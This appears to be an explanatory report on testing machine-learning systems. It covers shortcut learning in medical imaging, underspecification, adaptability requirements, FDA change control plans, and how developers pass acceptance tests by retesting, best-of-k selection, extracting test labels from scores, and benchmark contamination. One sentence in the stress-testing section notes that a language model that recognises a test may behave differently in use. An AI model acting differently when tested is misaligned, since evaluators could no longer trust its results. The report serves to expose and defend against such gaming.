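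The models had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from these collections, but DeGrave and colleagues measured only 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Those models did just as badly, with an AUROC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the others. The Spanish images with COVID-19 came from several hospitals and those without it from only one, at a different time, so the models could probably still rely on differences unrelated to the disease.

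The drop could also have occurred because the published images showed obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps nothing visible on the X-ray. The researchers checked this by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

To find out what the models relied on, researchers edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers that show which side of the body is which. The predicted probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. In the positive image, it fell only slightly, from over 99.99% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the marker itself mattered.

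These models probably did little harm. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thinks clinical use was rare or nonexistent, although at least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. COVID-Net would have been a poor choice for a clinic. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* reports that it raised false alarms on 55.3% of one collection of X-rays from before the pandemic and 23.4% of another. Another model, CoroNet, raised false alarms on 1.3% and 0.06% of the same collections.

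The researchers mainly blamed the data. Janizek told Physics World that collecting better data had a much larger effect than changing the model's design. DeGrave added that the directions researchers usually publish for building a model can produce a range of different models, because training involves chance.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out test data but work in different ways. Since test scores don't distinguish these models, which one the developer gets is largely a matter of luck.

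Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves a model's test score. As an example of such a shortcut, D'Amour and colleagues describe skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may carry information that the skin in the photograph does not, so a model has to use it to get the best possible test score, and every well-trained model will tend to have the same flaw. With underspecification, a model that uses the right features could score just as well as one that doesn't, and training may produce either.

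In their main experiment with photographs, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, all starting from a version that had already learned from 300 million other images. They then tested all of them on altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

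| Test | 50 copies of the standard model | 30 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All 50 copies of the standard model would pass an acceptance threshold of 75% on ImageNet. On pixelated images, though, a copy two standard deviations above the average scores about 25%, and a copy two standard deviations below it scores about 15%. ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered images. Even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, two copies with nearly the same accuracy classified 16% of the images differently.

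D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a model for diabetic eye disease as with pixelated photographs of household objects. They made ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had equally well-calibrated confidence on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

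A pass therefore applies to one trained model and is weaker evidence than it seems about the next model from the same process. This matters for agreements like the one that lets Apple retrain its blood-pressure alert. A study can show that the new version has kept its overall sensitivity and specificity, but it may still behave differently for people or conditions that the study hardly covered.

### What stress tests find and miss

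A stress test checks for one specific way a model might fail, instead of measuring average accuracy on ordinary cases. The easiest kind splits an existing test set into groups and scores each one. This would have exposed the two-hospital pneumonia model, because the researchers knew which hospital each image came from. It can't expose a shortcut based on a feature nobody recorded, such as inverted colours, and scores for small groups are unreliable. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model for skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than it did overall. The extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance for one of the four skin types they examined. Another had only 109 images, too few to conclude much.

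External data can catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but only if the shortcuts stop working at the new site, and many don't. Zech and colleagues mention that models for detecting collapsed lungs may learn to spot the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model could score well at every hospital that tests it on existing records, but miss emergency room patients who don't have a tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model can use sex as a clue and keep part of its score. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, even though the external AUROC was well above 0.5.

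Edited images provide the most direct evidence of what a model uses, because only one thing changes. But someone has to think of the edit first. To find possible edits, DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The network altered side markers and the brightness of the image borders, but it also altered the lungs, so a model had genuine signs to learn from too. An edit also doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the clue. Swapping the markers greatly changed one image's score but left the other image's answer the same.

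Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detector can separate the sick from the healthy, the data contain a shortcut based on that property. The detectors found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection put together by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can't find shortcuts based on properties that have no detector.

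### Larger and newer models

Models trained on huge and varied collections should rely less on any one shortcut, since a clue that works at one hospital fails across millions of other images. D'Amour and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for this: the larger model lost 31 points on pixelated images, while the standard one lost 56. But the larger model was also trained on far more images, so its size may not explain the improvement.

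*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 models that match pictures with text, examining size and data separately. One test asks whether a car is a city type or a country type, using artificial images that combine cars with misleading surroundings, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The score is the model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst. Two models had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (83.1% and 83.0%), which gave little basis for choosing between them, but they scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this test, where guessing would give about 50%.

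Larger models were usually better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. On the car test, the correlation was only 0.05, or 0.19 with differently worded text prompts. More training data still helped there, with a correlation of 0.41. When models differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower on the car test on average. But it scored higher about as often as it scored lower, so this is weak evidence that size does harm.

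Careful selection of the training data also seems to help. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7% on the car test, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two groups also differ in design, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole difference to curation. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems that companies now sell.

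*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5. On picture-based diagnosis questions from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the pictures and 82.9% without them. Without seeing a single image, it would have met an 80% acceptance threshold for reading medical images. The written cases may contain enough information for a good doctor to answer too, so this isn't necessarily a shortcut. The researchers therefore picked 175 questions from another journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the pictures and 66.3% with them.

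The wrong options accounted for some of that 37.7%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all of them with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the picture and rose to 90.9% with it. Contamination may also have contributed, since many of the questions are online. In another test, they swapped the picture in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read.

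Including the picture still raised scores by almost 29 points on the questions that needed it, which guessing from the text can't explain. Newer models also did better than older ones under the stress tests, which Gu and colleagues accept as real but modest progress. All the models they tested are now more than a year old.

Removing shortcuts can lower a model's score on the test used to accept it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading associations in realistic images, and even the best models often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with associations they had not seen before, but their overall performance fell. A developer whose model is just above the acceptance threshold on the ordinary test therefore has a reason to leave the shortcuts in.

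Text-only language models can be unstable in similar ways. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave reworded medical cases to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. All four identified urgent problems equally well. But GPT-5's score on the study's main index fell by 39% when the case contained emotional language, and in 5 of 40 cases it alone abandoned a correct judgement after the researchers added a contradiction. These failures show that details of the wording affected the model's answers, but not which clues it relied on. Stress tests also rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use, and a language model that can recognise a test may not.

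## How adaptability requirements are set, tested and gamed

A hospital that replaces its scanners may accept a temporary fall in accuracy if the software recovers quickly. Technical standards are of limited use for writing this condition into a contract, partly because engineers use "adaptability" to mean several different qualities.

### What adaptability means

ISO/IEC uses "functional adaptability" to mean learning from new data or past actions. A spam filter that retrains every night has it, unlike one that never changes after release. In technical specification 25058, ISO/IEC (2024) recommends that a system either learn continuously or retrain automatically. It also recommends that the organisation build a feedback loop that monitors the system, works out whether it needs to adapt, plans the update and carries it out. The organisation should also measure how well the system adapts to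 a new data set, but the specification gives no thresholds because these vary from system to system. A spam filter could have automatic retraining and a feedback loop and still get worse with each update.

In older software engineering, adaptability means how easily people can make a program work in a different environment, such as another operating system. ISO/IEC lists this kind of adaptability separately, under portability. A hospital might move its software to new servers without trouble and still not know whether the software will work with a new scanner.

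Machine-learning researchers, like the hospital, more often want to know how quickly accuracy recovers after a change. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines adaptability more broadly, as a system's ability to adjust its behaviour to new data or to changes in the modelling approach. One test it suggests is to train a model on one data set and score it on others with different characteristics. If accuracy stays nearly the same, the model counts as adaptable.

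But the model learns nothing from the new data in this test, so the test measures robustness, meaning how little accuracy falls, rather than adaptability. A model that drops to 70% and climbs back to 95% after 50 labelled examples would fail. Adel and colleagues also don't give a number for "nearly".

### A requirement that someone can test

A testable requirement for recovery needs a few numbers:

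after a named change, and with at most n labelled cases or t hours, accuracy on the new cases must be at least A, and accuracy on the old cases must not fall by more than f points

The limit f exists because training a model on new data can make it worse at what it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. A hospital that replaces three of its ten scanners still needs the software to read images from the other seven.

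Researchers who study models that learn one task after another use two related measures:

backward transfer = accuracy on the old task after adapting − accuracy on the old task before adapting

forward transfer = accuracy on the new task before training on it − accuracy of an untrained model on the new task

Forgetting makes backward transfer negative, so backward transfer must be no lower than −f. The requirement leaves out forward transfer, the head start that earlier training gives, because the hospital cares about the result, though a system with a bigger head start will often need fewer labels. Recovery time is how long the system takes, in hours or labelled cases, to reach A on the new cases and stay there. Staying there matters if the system updates itself continually, because one update can undo the gains of the last.

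When there are many tasks, researchers usually average the transfer figures. An average of zero can hide a five-point loss on one task if another task gains five points, so a buyer should set a maximum loss for each task.

Here are two invented systems that answer yes or no about a scan. Half the scans are positive, so an untrained model scores 50%. The hospital requires 90% on the new scanners and allows a loss of 2 points on the old ones:

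| Labelled scans from the new scanners | System A, new scanners | System A, old scanners | System B, new scanners | System B, old scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 94% | 82% | 93% |
| 50 | 79% | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| 200 | 86% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 93% | 92% | 92% |

System A passes with 1,000 labelled scans but fails by 4 points with 200. System B passes with either number, and its forward transfer is 32 points, compared with 24 for System A. But System A ends up more accurate, so a hospital that can afford 1,000 labels and will keep the scanners for ten years may prefer it.

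The labels also take time. If the hospital's experts label 20 scans a day, they need 10 working days for 200 scans and 50 for 1,000. Until then, someone else has to read the scans or check the software's answers. Adel and colleagues accept that some systems cannot adapt at all, and suggest switching them off in situations where this could do harm.

The hospital needs more labelled scans to test the retrained model, because it can't reuse the ones it retrained on. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that a system is above 90% accurate requires about 300 test scans if its true accuracy is 94%, and about 5,400 if it is 91%. After retraining System B on 200 scans, the hospital would therefore have to label about 5,400 more, 27 times as many, to confirm that it had recovered. It would be more practical to test recovery before buying, on scans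 from hospitals that already have the new machines.

The result also depends partly on chance, since a model may reach 93% after training on one set of 200 scans and only 88% after training on another. Careful testers repeat the retraining with several randomly chosen sets and state in advance how many runs must pass.

### Passing without adapting well

A developer who chooses the change a system must adapt to can choose a mild one. If the software scores 94% on the old scanners and 91% on the new ones with no retraining, it meets a 90% requirement without learning anything. The remedy is to score the system on the new data before it adapts, because reaching 90% is evidence of adaptability only if the system started below 90%. Adel and colleagues point out that adaptation is feasible only if the old and new data are somewhat similar, but a developer can use this to argue for testing on almost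 identical data. It is safer for the buyer to specify the change, based on what is likely to happen during the contract.

Labels from the new setting can also leak into the development work. Suppose a developer retrains a model on 200 labelled scans using twenty different configurations, then keeps the version that scores best on a test set of another 200. The retraining process has then used 400 labelled scans instead of 200, and the test score is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy. If all twenty versions have a true accuracy of 88%, the best of them will often score above 90% by luck.

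*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) examined this problem in methods for training image classifiers to work on kinds of images absent from the training data. In this setting, the developer is supposed to have no labels from the target. Researchers had chosen their settings in different ways, which made published results hard to compare. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the methods under equal conditions, ordinary training with careful tuning did about as well as the specialised methods. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers who use target labels to choose them should disclose it. A similar rule would suit an acceptance test, where n should include every target label that influenced the model.

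The budget may be too generous. A developer who has already seen System A's results will propose 1,000 labelled scans rather than 200. The budget should also include computing time, engineers' hours and the number of attempts. With enough of all these resources, a developer can replace the old model with a new one, which shows little about how well the old one adapts. A useful comparison is a fresh model trained on the same n cases, which an adaptable system should beat.

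Requiring a minimum improvement instead of a minimum final accuracy favours systems that start out poor. Suppose the hospital requires a gain of at least 10 points after 200 labelled scans. System A gains 12 points and passes, though it is right on only 86% of the new scans. System B gains 9 points and fails, though it is right on 91%. The developer of System B could pass by initially releasing a worse model.

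### The ARC Prize's 85% target

The ARC Prize is a public competition with a fixed threshold for learning new tasks from very few examples. Each of its ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so the system has to adapt each time, with only the example pairs as labelled cases. To unlock the Grand Prize, a team had to solve 85% of a private set of puzzles.

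The ARC Prize Foundation announced on December 4, 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that nobody had won the Grand Prize before and that the winning system used open-source AI without internet access.

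When AI reached the target depends on what the developers may use. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that this commercial model had already scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's servers, whereas the winning entries can run offline. An 85% threshold therefore needs to be stated with its conditions, just as the hospital's 90% needs to be stated with a number of labelled scans.

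The third version, ARC-AGI-3, builds the budget into the score. It puts a system into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (actions a human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1% for the level even though it solved it. This makes it hard to pass by trying everything. However, the formula counts only actions, so it doesn't limit how much the AI reasons between them.

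People can still tune the software around a model to games they know. The Decoder describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The official leaderboard therefore excludes such software.

It is harder to decide whether to allow more general settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the largest version of GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. With a threshold of 20%, the same model would fail in the first set-up and pass in the second. Chollet's answer was to accept settings that are available to all customers and not made for the benchmark, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

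Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000, using a standard set-up that lets a model carry its own notes forward. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, but Faisal notes that this required a special adapter from the provider.

### Change control plans for medical devices

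Medical regulators, by contrast, start with a device that is already accurate and try to ensure that updates don't make it less accurate. The FDA does this through predetermined change control plans, such as the one that lets Apple update its blood-pressure alert without a new application each time.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first, a description of the modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The second, a modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The third, an impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA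 issued the current version in August 2025, and its summary describes the same three parts.

One hypothetical example in the 2024 document is software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires that the false-alarm rate fall by a statistically significant amount and that sensitivity be no more than a set margin below the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it and record the change in its own files.

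If the retrained model could instead predict deterioration before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to add that claim, because the plan contains no test for it.

If an update misses the acceptance criteria, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the device as it is. A manufacturer that still wants to make the change will probably need to submit it for review, and releasing it without permission can lead to seizure of the product or a court order. If an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself, the manufacturer may run the test again. Retesting is reasonable when, say, a technician has loaded the wrong files, but it also gives a bad update another chance to pass. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of two independent tests is almost 10%.

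Several of the agency's recommendations address gaming. The manufacturer should keep test data away from the people who develop the model. If it plans to reuse test data, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about the data. It should also check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another.

As a safeguard, the law requires a competitor that uses the device as its comparison to compare its own product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later submission.

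A plan of this kind allows adaptation but doesn't require it. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes the plans as entirely optional, and a manufacturer that has one needn't make the changes in it. If new scanners cut a device's accuracy by ten points, the plan itself sets no deadline for restoring it. The manufacturer's other duties, including monitoring after release, still apply. A hospital that needs accuracy restored within ten days has to write that into its own contract.

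### How small losses add up

If each update only has to be nearly as good as the version it replaces, the small losses can add up to a large one. The same thing can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, which drug researchers call bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to AI medical devices. An update could be up to 5 points worse than its comparator on sensitivity or specificity, provided it was better on the other. Such a trade may be worthwhile, but the simulated manufacturer alternated which measure it sacrificed, with each update losing 2.5 points on one and gaining 1.25 on the other. Each update looked acceptable on its own, but every two successive updates lowered both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points.

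In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end:

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
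| Test against every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the latest version worked well in the second simulation, but in the first, performance fell by more than 7 points. Testing against the original version prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it allowed the device to lose much of its earlier improvement, since a model only had to be about as good as the original. Testing against every approved version worked well in both simulations.

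This affects how much protection the American plans give. Apple's comparison with the first release keeps sensitivity from falling far below the level the FDA cleared, but a later version can still lose improvements made in between. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the last one, but improvements can still be lost gradually. For example, a device with a one-point margin might start at 80% sensitivity and improve to 90%. Eleven more updates could then each lose a point, bringing it down to 79%. Each would be within one point of the version before and no more than one point below the original. Comparing each update with every approved version would stop the decline at 89%.

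The stricter rule can delay patients' access to better software. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a series of updates, so it requires stronger evidence for each one. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose updates were all large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period under the stricter rule, 77.1% when updates had to pass only against the latest version, and 79.0% when the regulator approved everything.

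Another remedy is to limit the total loss across updates. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) lists both this and comparison with a fixed version, but its experiments test neither over a series of releases. If the limit is 2 points and the first update loses 1.5, later updates may lose only 0.5 more in total. The paper also recommends dividing the allowed chance of error among the attempts. Otherwise, a manufacturer that submits twenty bad updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, can expect to get one approved.

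Manufacturers may have reasons to submit many updates. Feng and colleagues mention that companies have changed medical products to make comparison harder for competitors, extend patents, or sell something as new and improved. A company could also improve its record by switching back and forth between two models that each pass against the other, since the added harmless approvals lower the share of bad ones. For that reason, one of Feng and colleagues' rules gives credit only for updates that prove superior to an earlier standard.

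A developer who accepts an update only when its validation score goes up can still be misled. *BRIDGE* (2026) examines this common rule across five datasets, where between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model or were worse. The validation cases weren't in the training data, but developers had used them to choose the update, so the winning score was partly luck. The paper counts a tie as a failure because replacing a model has costs and risks even when nothing improves.

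All these rules work best when the patient population stays the same, but hospitals often want an update because it has changed. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which which of two models did better depended on when they were tested. The strict rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, against 71.2% for never updating, because bad updates looked good when tested. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that limit errors even when the data shift. Feng and colleagues also suggest a simpler safeguard, in which the automatic rule handles quick updates and experts review the whole device every couple of years.

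## How developers pass a test without the required accuracy

A developer whose system falls slightly short of an acceptance threshold can often pass without improving the system, most simply by taking the test again.

### Retesting and picking the best

Suppose a buyer requires 90% accuracy, tests on 500 cases and compares the observed score with the threshold. A system with a true accuracy of 89% can expect 445 right answers and needs 450, so it passes about 26% of the time. If the developer may try ten times, with 500 new cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is:

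1 − (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 95%

The ten entries could be ten versions of the model that differ only in their random seed. Whichever one passes, the buyer still gets 89% accuracy. A bigger test makes such a pass much less likely. With 5,000 cases, one attempt passes about 1% of the time, and at least one of ten passes about 11% of the time.

Picking the best version gains less if the buyer scores them all on the same 500 cases. A test set that happens to contain few hard cases raises every version's score, and an unusually hard one lowers them all, so the versions share much of their luck. They also tend to make the same mistakes. On average, the best of k equally good versions scores above its true accuracy by:

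expected gain = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single score, 1.4 points in this example. The correlation between two versions' errors is ρ, and m is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. If one version is right and the other wrong on about 5% of the cases, ρ is 0.75:

| | One attempt | Best of ten, same cases | Best of ten, new cases each time |
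|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass | 26% | 56% | 95% |
| Average gain from luck | 0 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies picked the best of many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. It has no pass mark, but a high rank is good publicity. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

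They entered two identical copies of one of their own models to measure the effect of chance. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is no larger than chance would produce, but a company that can hide the lower score moves up four places without improving its model. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Each entry collects new votes, so retesting on Chatbot Arena is more like the last column of the table than the middle one.

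Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they had complained to the site's organisers about unequal treatment before starting the study. They could count Meta's private versions but could not see how those versions scored, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta gained.

A buyer can check whether a version passed by luck by testing it again on new cases. In the example, a version with 89% accuracy would again have only a 26% chance of passing. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version entered and limit how many a company may test at once, for instance to three. They also found no guarantee that customers get the version on the leaderboard. Similarly, a developer could submit one version for an acceptance test and ship another.

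### Learning a test set from its scores

Even when the answers stay secret, each score tells the developer a little about them. Take a test with 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A developer who has never looked at the cases submits a list of random answers. It will score about 50%, but rarely exactly 50%. If it scores 51.5%, it agrees with the answer key slightly more than chance would predict. If it scores 48.5%, the reversed list does. After collecting k such lists, the developer takes a majority vote on each of the n cases. The combined list should then score about:

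accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k ÷ (π × n)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives a test accuracy of 60% with 100 submissions and 79% with 1,000. The method doesn't help on new cases, because it fits only the test set's labels. Hardly anyone would do this in an acceptance test, but a developer does a milder version by keeping every change that raises the test score and dropping those that lower it.

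Researchers have designed scoring rules that reveal less about the test data. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 5 points, nearly every random list in the example would get the same score, and the developer would have nothing to combine. However, the developer also wouldn't learn of real improvements smaller than the step.

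The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in the same year, compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, the developer sees the test figure with random noise added. The tester can release only a limited number of these noisy figures before the test set is used up.

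An acceptance test can answer only "pass" or "fail", because the developer doesn't need a score. Suppose the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier answer is "fail", so the developer could have planned the whole series of submissions in advance. If each system below the required accuracy has at most a chance α of passing, the chance that any of k such systems passes is at most k × α, however the developer chooses them. With ten attempts and an α of 0.5%, that chance is at most 5%. This limit is no longer guaranteed if the tester also reveals which cases the system got wrong.

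Reusing test data seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Competitors repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. If they had tuned their models to the visible part, their scores should have dropped on the hidden part, but the researchers found little sign of such a drop. The second ImageNet test set, discussed earlier, also gave little support to the idea that years of reuse had caused the fall in accuracy.

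One reason is that competitors submit similar models trained on real data rather than lists of random answers. But Kaggle's competitors also know that the hidden data will decide the prize, so they have little to gain from chasing the visible score. A developer facing an acceptance test on a single reused test set has more to gain. Half a point of overfitting that barely affects a ranking can raise a model from 89.6% to 90.1%, enough to pass a 90% threshold.

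Repeated testing can also supply training data. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena receive many of the prompts that visitors enter. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data, then scored them on ArenaHard, a test set whose results closely track Arena rankings. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Chipmakers can similarly tune their products to the programs in a benchmark.

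### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination makes it possible to pass by remembering. If a model has memorised a share c of the test answers and is right on a share a of the other cases, its score is:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 85% must have memorised a third of the test answers to score 90%, while one with a true accuracy of 89% must have memorised only about 9% of them.

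SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, was badly exposed to this. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests. But both the projects and their programmers' original fixes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested models for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and up to 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorised. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little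 more than its ID number. In the strongest cases, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

The tests also had faults that made memorization more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.

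A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a task, even though an engineer who solves it well will usually fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included that setting and the approximate software version that introduced it.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further small gains might reflect memorization as much as skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It did not estimate how many points memorization had added to any model's score, so its findings are a stronger reason to avoid using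 the benchmark for close decisions than to doubt any particular score.

OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. An automated check with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be for incomplete fixes, because some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted them.

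### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, may reject code that passes every test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The main analysis used the changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected changes were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

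The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so the unadjusted results make AI changes look worse than they should. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

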